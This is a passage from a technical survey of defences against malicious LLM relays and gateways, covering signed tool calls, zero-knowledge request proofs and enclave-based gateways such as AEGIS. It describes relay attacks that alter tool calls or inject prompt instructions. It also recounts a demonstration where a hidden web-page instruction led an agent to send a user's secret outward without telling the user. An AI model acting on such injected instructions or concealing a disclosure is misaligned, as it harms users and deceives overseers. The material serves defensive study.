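*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) applies both ideas to AI responses. A provider signs its responses and publishes a policy of "all" or "none". Under "all", the user's software treats an unsigned response as invalid. This is one person's proposal, and the IETF listed the earlier version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, as an individual submission.

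### What the provider signs in sign-c

The design adds a signing program at the provider and a small verifying program on the user's machine, between the agent and the relay. Neither the agent nor the provider's API has to change.

The signature covers only the tool calls, in order, with each one's identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, which gives the agent the reason the model stopped writing. The explanation for the developer and the token counts are not signed. Luo and colleagues compared different choices of fields on 439 pairs of original and altered responses. The alterations went undetected when the signature left out the fields that cause actions. Adding the explanation to those fields made the verifier reject every legitimate response that a relay had reformatted.

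Relays often reorder or respace data as they forward it, which would change its hash. The signer therefore first puts the fields into a standard form, written κ, and then signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request, *c* is the tool calls and H is a hash function. The verifier calculates *b* again from the request it sent and the tool calls it received. It passes the response to the agent only if the two versions match exactly and the signature is valid. The session and turn stop a relay from reusing an old signed tool call, such as a refund that the agent has already paid.

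Suppose a model answers a customer's complaint by calling a refund tool for order 5512, with an amount of $40. The table uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters, to show what the verifier would do:

| What the relay does | Tool call in standard form | Hash | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the response unchanged | refund, amount 40, order 5512 | 8d1f | Accept |
| Swaps the two arguments and removes a space | refund, amount 40, order 5512 | 8d1f | Accept |
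| Changes the amount to $400 | refund, amount 400, order 5512 | e27a | Reject |
| Removes the signature | refund, amount 40, order 5512 | 8d1f | Reject |
| Rewrites the explanation beside the call | refund, amount 40, order 5512 | 8d1f | Accept |

In the last case, a person who approves each refund would see the true amount but might read a false reason for it. Some agents run code that the model writes in its ordinary text, so for those agents the standard form would have to cover that text too.

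The verifier can reject an unsigned response only if it already has a record that the provider signs its responses. It can't get this information from the relay, because a dishonest relay would report that the provider doesn't sign. If the user's machine can reach the provider directly, the verifier downloads the public key and signing policy from the provider's domain. Otherwise both come with the verifier's installer, much as browsers come with a list of websites that require encryption. The relay can then only forward the genuine tool call or forward nothing, and users would notice if nothing arrived.

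Signing would also help customers detect model substitution. A relay that sent a request to another company's cheaper model could not produce a signature that matched the expected key, so customers could detect the switch without asking the model 25 trivia questions. Signing would not catch a provider that ran a cheaper model of its own and signed the response under the wrong model's name.

### The test on new-api

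Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source relay program, and supplied the signing program themselves in place of a provider. In their attack experiments, agents carried out altered tool calls that the developer's usual checks did not detect. With sign-c, the verifier rejected all the altered responses, including 411 from coding tasks. It accepted the unaltered versions of those coding responses and all 694 unaltered responses from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents.

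The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, about two thirds of it for signing. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds to respond, so the added delay was 0.0167% of the response time. If a model answered in one second, the delay would be about 0.3%, still too little to notice.

The test produced no false rejections, but the only honest changes it included were reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't cover gateways that reassemble streamed responses, which arrive in pieces, or convert between providers' formats. Many gateways do both. If a gateway makes a change that the standard form doesn't allow for, the verifier will reject every response with that change. Trying sign-c on ten different gateways would therefore be more informative than trying thousands more responses on new-api.

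The verifier also can't recover the original call when it blocks an altered one. This is probably why agents with sign-c completed fewer of users' tasks on AgentDojo during an attack (80.9%) than agents did with no attack and no defence (87.2%).

### When the relay changes the prompt

A relay that can't change the tool call can still change the prompt. Suppose a developer asks for a summary of a project's files, and the relay adds an instruction to delete them. The model may then produce the harmful tool call itself, and the provider will sign it, unaware that the prompt was changed.

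In sign-c, the user's verifier signs each request and the provider checks that signature. It isn't clear how well this protects the wording of a prompt, because a prompt is mostly prose, and Luo and colleagues define the standard form by tool calls and the finish reason and leave prose outside the signature. An optional encryption layer would protect the wording more reliably by hiding everything except the fields needed for routing, such as the model's name. But it would also stop an organisation's own gateway from filtering prompts.

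Flores is more lenient. The provider signs a hash of the request it received, and the user's software checks this against the request it sent. If they differ, the software warns the user but doesn't reject the response, because gateways routinely add system instructions, tool descriptions and safety text. If a gateway adds something to every request, the warning would appear every time, and users would probably start ignoring it.

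*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate permitted additions from other changes. An independent auditor first approves a private collection of texts that the relay may add. The provider signs a certificate that covers the request it processed and the response it returned. The relay then proves to the customer that the request contained all the customer's messages unchanged and that any additions came from the approved collection. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify these claims without seeing the data behind them.

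The October 2026 relay measurements did not establish whether relays with thousands of surplus input tokens were adding hidden instructions. The proof could have answered this, because a relay with unapproved instructions could not have produced it.

The provider's certificate took an average of 3.84 milliseconds to generate. The relay's proof about the request took 4.24 seconds, but the relay can do most of that work while the model is writing. In conversations that stayed with one model, the customer waited 0.11 seconds longer per turn. The system handles additions but not deletions, so a gateway that masked customers' names before sending a prompt would fail the check. The proof also depends on the provider being honest and not colluding with the relay.

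### Hostile software on the user's machine

Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software from their threat model, a large omission given the package attacks of 2026. The verifier sits between the agent and the relay, so a malicious SDK inside the application could change a tool call after the verifier had approved it. Response signatures would not have limited what the malicious version of Mistral's SDK could do in May.

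Users also have to install and update the verifier, so an attacker could replace it too. An attacker who took over its release pipeline, as happened at LiteLLM in October, could publish a version that has a valid signature but approves every response. If the installer includes the provider's key, the attacker could replace that as well. Luo and colleagues warn that a relay that also supplies its customers' software could do the same, so the verifier has to come from another source.

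The verifier can at least be small and change rarely, unlike a gateway that supports more than 100 model APIs. That should make it easier to review and rebuild from source.

### Stolen signing keys

A thief with the provider's signing key could sign any tool call. To use the key against an agent, the thief would also need to control a point between the agent and the provider, for example by running a relay or breaking into a gateway. A customer's API key is much less useful to a thief. It can be used to get genuine signed responses, but only to the thief's own requests, and the verifier would reject those responses if the request or session didn't match the agent's.

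Providers do have to plan for such thefts, as OpenAI's two replacements of its software-signing certificates in the spring of 2026 show.

Flores distinguishes a retired key from a compromised one. If a provider routinely retires a key, signatures made before its retirement remain valid. If someone may have stolen the key, every signature made with it becomes invalid, because a thief could backdate new signatures. The provider's customers would then lose the signed evidence they had collected before the theft.

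The list of valid keys in this proposal expires after a set time, with one hour recommended, so users' software would stop accepting a stolen key fairly quickly. A stolen key built into sign-c's installer could stay in use much longer, because each user would have to update the verifier.

### Harmful actions that the model chose

A model can produce a harmful tool call without any interference on the path. It may misunderstand the task or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. The provider would still sign that tool call, and the signature would be valid. Flores likewise says that signatures in general are not evidence of quality or safety.

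Signed responses therefore don't reduce the need for approval prompts and limits on what the agent may do. Signatures could make people less careful if an agent's interface showed a "verified" mark beside each command.

Signatures would help in an investigation, though. If an agent deleted a company's files, a valid signature would show that the command came from the provider and not from the gateway, even if the investigator couldn't get the provider's stored copy.

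### Gateways that edit responses on purpose

Organisations often install a gateway to change the traffic passing through it. LiteLLM describes faithful translation between providers as its core job. A filter may also remove a dangerous tool call or replace it with a refusal. The sign-c verifier cannot distinguish a filter working as intended from an attacker, because in both cases the tool calls no longer match the signature.

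If the filter only removed a dangerous call, rejecting the edited response would at least be safe, since the agent would do nothing. But if the filter corrected a file path or masked a customer's address, the agent would stop when it should have continued. The organisation could let the gateway sign its edited responses with a second key, but whoever compromised the gateway could use that key too.

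Email has had this problem for years, because a server that adds a footer to a message can break its DKIM signature. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that a server which edits a message should attach instructions for undoing the edit and add its own signature. The recipient can then restore the original, check the first signature and find out which server changed what.

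A similar rule could suit AI gateways. For example, the verifier could let a gateway remove tool calls but not add them, and an administrator could review the recorded edits. This would work less well for a filter that hides personal data, because the instructions for undoing the edit would contain the hidden text. Clayton and colleagues' specification is still a draft, last updated on 1 November 2026, and covers only email.

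### OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items

A LiteLLM failure in February 2026 shows how a cryptographic check can conflict with routing. OpenAI's models can return "reasoning items", which contain their encrypted intermediate reasoning steps. The agent can't read these items but sends them back with its next request so that the model can continue. OpenAI ties each item to the organisation whose API key produced it and rejects it if it arrives under another organisation's key.

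Large customers often spread their requests over several accounts or regions to avoid usage limits. LiteLLM's router treated these accounts as interchangeable. According to LiteLLM, the first request in a conversation succeeded, but follow-up requests failed whenever the router sent them to an account in a different organisation. If a router picks at random among *n* accounts, each in a different organisation, a follow-up goes to the wrong one with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 50% with two accounts and 80% with five.

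To prevent the errors, LiteLLM began labeling each encrypted item with the account that produced it. When the item comes back, the gateway reads the label, chooses that account and removes the label before forwarding the item to OpenAI. LiteLLM put the label in both the item's identifier and its encrypted content, because some agents, including Codex, don't always return the identifier. Always sending a user to the same account would also have prevented the errors, but it would have limited each user to that account's quota.

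The first version of the fix missed streamed responses. Codex receives its responses that way, so its users kept getting errors until LiteLLM corrected this on 3 March. Luo and colleagues have not tested for false rejections in some conditions, including streaming.

The check worked as OpenAI designed it, and the failure came from a gateway built on the assumption that any account could continue any conversation. Signed responses would create similar problems. For instance, many gateways switch to another provider when the first is unavailable, and the verifier would reject the replacement's responses unless it already had that provider's key.

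LiteLLM's solution also required editing the responses. Those edits probably wouldn't affect sign-c, which doesn't sign reasoning items. Flores proposes that providers sign the exact content of the response rather than a standard form of it, so that two programs can't disagree about which parts count. Under that rule, LiteLLM's labels would have broken the signature on every response with an encrypted item.

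At least one major provider already runs cryptographic checks on individual parts of its responses. OpenAI checks a reasoning item when it is sent back to OpenAI, but the agent has no way to run this check itself.

### Who would have to adopt signing, and why

No major provider is known to sign its tool calls as of December 2026. Liu and colleagues found none in April, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeated that finding in its 2 October revision. Also in October, Yao and colleagues treated signing as something providers would still have to adopt. Luo and colleagues have already reported the gap, along with a proposed fix, to new-api's maintainers and to agent vendors, including Anthropic.

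Signing responses would be technically easy to introduce. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the signature in a single response header and publish its key at a fixed address on its own domain. Software that doesn't recognise the header would ignore it. One provider could therefore start alone, and its customers would benefit as soon as they installed a verifier.

Yao and colleagues expect providers to sign their responses to protect their reputations. A provider whose model appears to have deleted a customer's files would want to be able to show that the relay wrote the command. Providers would also benefit if relays could no longer sell cheaper models under their names.

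Providers also have reasons to hesitate. When a provider's own model causes harm, a signed response is lasting evidence against the provider and is harder to dispute than an unsigned one. A provider that signed every response would also have to keep its signing system running, because a fault there would make users' agents reject genuine responses. Some relays resell access in countries where the provider restricts it, so the provider may not want to make those relays safer to use.

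*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from these incentives. It argues that detecting bad relays isn't enough, and that a defence must suit users, relays and providers for them to adopt it. The paper combines existing mechanisms into a series of phases, each meant to benefit its adopters immediately. A prototype that works with LiteLLM improved users' privacy with overhead the paper calls acceptable.

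Phased adoption seems more realistic than waiting for every provider to agree on a standard, but a prototype can't show whether companies would respond to the incentives. Large business customers could probably do the most to persuade providers, by asking for signed responses in their contracts. Users who can't wait need protection that works without the provider's cooperation, such as a gateway that runs inside an enclave.

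## AEGIS: a gateway whose operator cannot read or change the traffic

AEGIS, a gateway design that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, protects traffic without help from the model provider. The only part that handles readable text runs inside an enclave, and software on the user's machine checks that part before sending it anything. The operator still controls accounts and billing but cannot read a prompt or rewrite a tool call.

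### How remote attestation works

An enclave denies access even to the server's administrator and operating system. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, and the customer who controls the data.

Isolation alone doesn't tell a distant user which code is in the enclave, and the operator could have loaded anything. Remote attestation lets the user find out:

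1. When the operator loads a program into the enclave, the platform computes a hash of the exact software image, called its measurement.
2. The user's software sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate that the enclave uses for its encrypted connection.
4. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
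5. If everything matches, it sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The certificate hash ties the statement to the connection in use. Without the hash, the operator could pass on a genuine statement from an enclave while receiving the user's text on a different machine.

### What runs inside the enclave

AEGIS puts only a small forwarding component in an enclave. Putting the whole gateway there would also protect the text, but users would have to trust a large program that changes often. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the component, which forwards requests and responses and holds the list of permitted destinations. Logins, budgets, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary server, called the host.

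Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent sends its request to a sidecar, a small program on the developer's machine, which carries out the attestation and then encrypts the request for the enclave. The enclave queries the host for the account to use. The query includes the developer's gateway credential and a few labels, such as the model's name, but none of the prompt. The host returns an account, a provider key and the name of a destination. The reply has no field for a network address, so the enclave looks up the name in its own list. It forwards the request, relays the response piece by piece, and afterwards reports the token count to the host.

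The enclave forwards request and response text byte for byte, so LiteLLM's July fault, which moved system messages, could not happen in such a gateway. But this also means AEGIS can't translate between providers' formats, so the agent must use the right format for its provider.

Provider keys remain on the host, where malware like that in the LiteLLM packages could still steal them, although it could not read the prompts. Xie and colleagues mention encrypting the keys for the enclave as a possible extension.

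### From audited source to the running copy

A dishonest operator could write a program that copies every prompt, load it into an enclave and get a valid attestation for it. The attestation would correctly identify the program, but a user who had not seen the source code would not know what the program did. *OpenPcc* (2026) makes this criticism of Google's Private AI Compute, which is closed-source and has no binary that outsiders can inspect.

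AEGIS therefore combines attestation with the package defences. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions, signs a record of them and the resulting measurement, and adds the record to a public append-only log. A user audits the source, rebuilds the image and checks that the measurement matches. The sidecar then pins this measurement and requires it from the live enclave at the start of every session.

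In this example with invented measurements, the honest source builds to 6f2a and an altered version builds to b913:

| What the operator does | Pinned measurement | Attested measurement | What the sidecar does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program that the user audited | 6f2a | 6f2a | Sends the request |
| Runs an altered copy | 6f2a | b913 | Refuses |
| Replays an old attestation | 6f2a | 6f2a, with an old random number | Refuses |
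| Publishes altered source, which the user rebuilds without reading | b913 | b913 | Sends the request |

In the last case, the rebuild, the pin and the attestation all succeed, but the operator still gets the text. Similarly, rebuilding XZ Utils from its malicious archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

Attestation lets a relay's customers check the copy that is running, which none of the package defences can do for them.

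The design would also have slowed an attacker like the one who took over LiteLLM's pipeline in October. A malicious forwarding component would have had a new measurement, and users who had pinned the old one would have sent it nothing. But Xie and colleagues also let users who don't rebuild the image accept a new measurement signed by a key they already trust. Those users would be as exposed as LiteLLM's were, because a thief with the key could sign a malicious version, though the public log would preserve evidence of it.

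### Is the code small enough to audit?

The trusted forwarding code is 851 lines in five files, which a careful programmer could probably read in a day. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative, a gateway from OpenGradient that does much more inside its enclave.

To test whether AI could do the audit, the researchers planted ten faults, each breaking one of the design's security rules. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing a destination whose path didn't belong to its host and a fault that let the host control the model named in the request. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean code.

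The trial was small, and the faults were separate examples in a minimal test version. An attacker like Jia Tan would try much harder to make a fault look innocent. Xie and colleagues don't treat the trial as proof that an audit would be complete, and they have not yet proved mathematically that the forwarding code leaks nothing to the host.

The enclave image also contains a toolkit and a base system, and a compiler and other tools produce it. Other projects also use this software, so Xie and colleagues expect the community to audit it once for everyone. XZ Utils was a shared component too, but the community didn't find its backdoor by auditing it. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to minimise what they trust implicitly when building an enclave.

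### Tests of misconduct and speed

Xie and colleagues tested four kinds of misconduct by a gateway operator: rewriting a tool call, swapping the name of a package in an install command, attacking only under certain conditions, and copying secrets from requests. All four succeeded on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. They also gave the host an unknown destination and tried to redirect requests to an attacker's server, but the enclave followed neither instruction. They captured the traffic passing through the host during a live request and found only encrypted data.

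These tests fit the design better than a detection rate would, because AEGIS doesn't try to recognise attacks. The host never has the readable text, so waiting for a condition such as 50 requests before attacking doesn't give it any more access.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code added 3.7 milliseconds when it ran outside an enclave, so the enclave accounted for about two milliseconds. AEGIS added 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request and 183 to a four-megabyte request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. These figures come from a modified image connected to a local stand-in for the provider, which removed the variation in real providers' response times.

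The researchers also sent 100 requests through each of the OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google Gemini interfaces. All 300 succeeded, with median response times of about 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

OpenRouter is itself a relay, so it can read or alter a request after AEGIS delivers it unchanged. The user's attestation doesn't cover that step. Xie and colleagues propose that AEGIS could also require the next relay to prove what it is running, but the prototype doesn't do this yet.

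### What the operator can still see and choose

AEGIS depends on an honest provider, sound enclave hardware and a sidecar that performs its checks correctly. Like sign-c's verifier, the sidecar can't protect users from malware on their own machines.

The operator chooses the account and destination for each request but can't change the model named inside it. The prototype has only three valid destinations, all defined in the audited image. But the operator owns the provider accounts, so it could read any stored requests that a provider lets account holders view. A user who wants to keep prompts from the operator would also need to know how the provider stores them.

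The operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted message. Xie and colleagues cite research in which an eavesdropper used these patterns to work out the length of each token in a response and then reconstruct some of the text. A gateway operator would find this easier than most eavesdroppers would, because it handles all the connections and can send known prompts to learn the patterns. AEGIS doesn't yet pad messages to a standard size, but the enclave could do so, and the operator could not switch the padding off.

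Finally, the operator can block requests or cut responses short. The sidecar would detect an incomplete response, but no enclave can force an operator to keep a service running.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

AEGIS excludes physical attacks and leaks through the processor's internal behavior, although both have broken enclaves in practice.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers placed a device between a server's memory modules and their slots and extracted secrets from enclaves. SC Media reports that TEE.fail used cheap electronics and could obtain the keys that sign attestations, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. With such a key, an operator could sign a statement that the audited code was running when it wasn't, and the user's sidecar would accept it.

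These attacks require physical access. AEGIS's prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so a gateway operator renting a server from Amazon could not attach such a device. The user must then trust Amazon, which signs the attestations. AWS (2026) points to a 2023 outside review of the Nitro system's security claims and to a formally verified isolation component that it launched in 2026. An operator with enclaves on its own premises does have physical access, and *TEE Anchor* notes that existing attestation can't show which organisation a machine belongs to.

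Attackers don't always need physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

According to SC Media UK, other researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attack in which the user verifies a genuine server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other products. Anjuna, which sells a competing approach, attributes the work to TU Dresden and argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the problem is narrower than the headlines suggested. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that some of these attacks need a stolen, reusable credential, and proposes a fresh attestation for each connection.

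AEGIS also uses the certificate hash to tie its attestation to the connection. In its formal model, an attacker can obtain attestations for any image except the one the user pinned. The model therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has extracted keys from a machine running the genuine image, and doesn't show whether AEGIS would resist this type of diversion attack.

Even with these weaknesses, attacking an enclave takes much more skill than reading text on an ordinary gateway. AEGIS would probably stop most anonymous resellers in the relay market. It offers less assurance against an operator with its own hardware and a strong reason to read one customer's traffic.

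### Gateways that also prove which route they took

AEGIS shows that the enclave forwarded a request faithfully, but it gives the user little control over the route. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, also from June 2026, addresses this with an enclave that follows a contract the user sends with each request. The enclave also converts requests for different providers.

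For example, a contract might require the gateway to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. If the gateway goes straight to B, the user's software rejects the result, even though B is a permitted provider. An attestation of the gateway's code could not show which route the gateway took, because the same code can take either one.

After each response, the enclave signs a record of the providers it tried, the reason for each failure, the token counts and the charge. With *n*<sub>i</sub> input tokens, of which *n*<sub>c</sub> came from the cache, and *n*<sub>o</sub> output tokens, the charge is

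*β* = (*λ*<sub>i</sub>(*n*<sub>i</sub> − *n*<sub>c</sub>) + *λ*<sub>c</sub>*n*<sub>c</sub> + *λ*<sub>o</sub>*n*<sub>o</sub>) / 10<sup>6</sup>

where each *λ* is a price per million tokens that the user has already accepted. At invented prices of $5, $0.50 and $25, a request with 40,000 input tokens, 30,000 of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens would cost $0.115. The enclave takes the counts directly from the provider, so the operator can't inflate them.

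The record also contains a hash of the request that the enclave prepared for the provider. The user's software can recalculate the hash, and hidden instructions would cause a mismatch.

If the record is public, the hash can reveal which prompt a company sent. An outsider who knows that the company sent one of two possible prompts can hash both and see which result matches the record, without breaking any encryption.

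This design also keeps provider keys inside the enclave, where malware on the operator's server could not steal them. In a test that sent one request at a time, the gateway added 0.44 milliseconds of delay at the 95th percentile, but the test ran on a single computer without an enclave. A version on Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route. The researchers tested switching between providers only with simulated responses.

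OpenGradient's gateway offers signed receipts that outsiders can check later. Xie and colleagues object that its users verify the enclave only after they receive a response, by which time the gateway already has their text.

| | AEGIS | OpenGradient's gateway | Evidence-bound gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside the enclave | Forwards text unchanged | Converts requests, selects providers, handles payment | Converts requests, follows the user's contract, calculates the charge |
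| When the user checks the enclave | Before sending | After receiving | Before sending |
| Signed record for the user | None | Receipt for the response | Route, usage, charge and response |

*C8s* (2026) describes another attested system, which can add a separate relay in front of the gateway. The relay sees the user's network address and the gateway sees the text, but neither sees both. This hides who is asking, which AEGIS doesn't attempt.

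### Where the filters and logs would have to go

Customers of a commercial relay lose no oversight when the operator can no longer read their traffic, because the operator wasn't checking it for them. An organisation that runs its own gateway would lose some oversight with AEGIS. Its administrators could still enforce budgets and see which credential made each request, but they could not filter prompts, mask personal data or keep a copy of the conversation. If an employee pasted a customer's medical records into a prompt, the gateway could not detect them.

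The organisation could move these functions to the user's machine and put a filter between the agent and the sidecar, where the text is still readable. It would then have to maintain the filter on every laptop and server instead of in one place. Malware on a machine could also disable that machine's filter, although compromising one laptop would not affect the others.

The model provider can also monitor the traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated software reviews related requests together without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. The staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert. According to OpenAI, the requests are reviewed together because some misuse is only visible across several of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system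 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks about remote access.

Anthropic chose a different approach for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August it required business customers of these models to accept 30 days of data retention, which it called "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", Axios reported. Customers lose some privacy, but the provider's copy of the data remains available to investigators.

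Both approaches would be awkward with AEGIS, because several users may share an operator's provider accounts. The provider could mistake requests from different people for one person's pattern, or miss a pattern spread over several accounts. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts with information from their own systems, but with AEGIS the customer is the gateway's operator, who cannot read the text.

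An organisation could instead put the filter inside the enclave. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs an open-source filter together with an agent. The enclave measures the filter and signs a statement that links the filter to a particular response. The user can confirm that the filter ran without seeing the agent's private instructions. In simulated attacks, users' checks detected every change to the filter, the response or the signed statement.

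Running in the enclave made responses and filtering about 34% slower on average. The larger problem is that the filter can miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one filter that Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of it. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source filter and look for ways around it, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. In their experiment, the enclave sent the text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, so the user also had to trust an outside relay with the text and the verdict.

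A filter that blocks harmful requests doesn't give people a log to investigate. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called CORDE. CORDE keeps text sealed by default. Software in the enclave may release part of the text only after recording the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a tamper-evident log that the user can read. The log runs in a second enclave, and the user can check that both enclaves use the same log.

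In a demonstration of AEGIS, a user gave an agent a secret and then asked for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contained a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the secret to an outside address without mentioning it. The log recorded the disclosure. An investigating agent then read the conversation inside the enclave and reported the cause to the provider without revealing the secret. Logging added 0.44% to the time for a typical task, and all 13,402 outside requests in the main test matched their log entries.

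CORDE did not prevent the leak, and it relies on users to read their logs. It also assumes that a provider won't do anything its users could detect. That seems reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect but not for an anonymous relay. Still, an organisation could adopt the same rule for its own gateway, so that its security team could read a flagged conversation but doing so would always leave a record.

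*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) goes further and proposes an auditor who runs safety checks on encrypted text and returns an encrypted result. The auditor never reads the conversation but has to follow the agreed procedure honestly.

Filters also need frequent updates, and inside an enclave every update changes the measurement. When an organisation updates its filter to block a newly discovered bypass, users can wait for an audit of the new version, but until then they must either use a filter with a known hole or stop work. If they accept the new version because the organisation has signed it, they are relying on the signing key again. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems.
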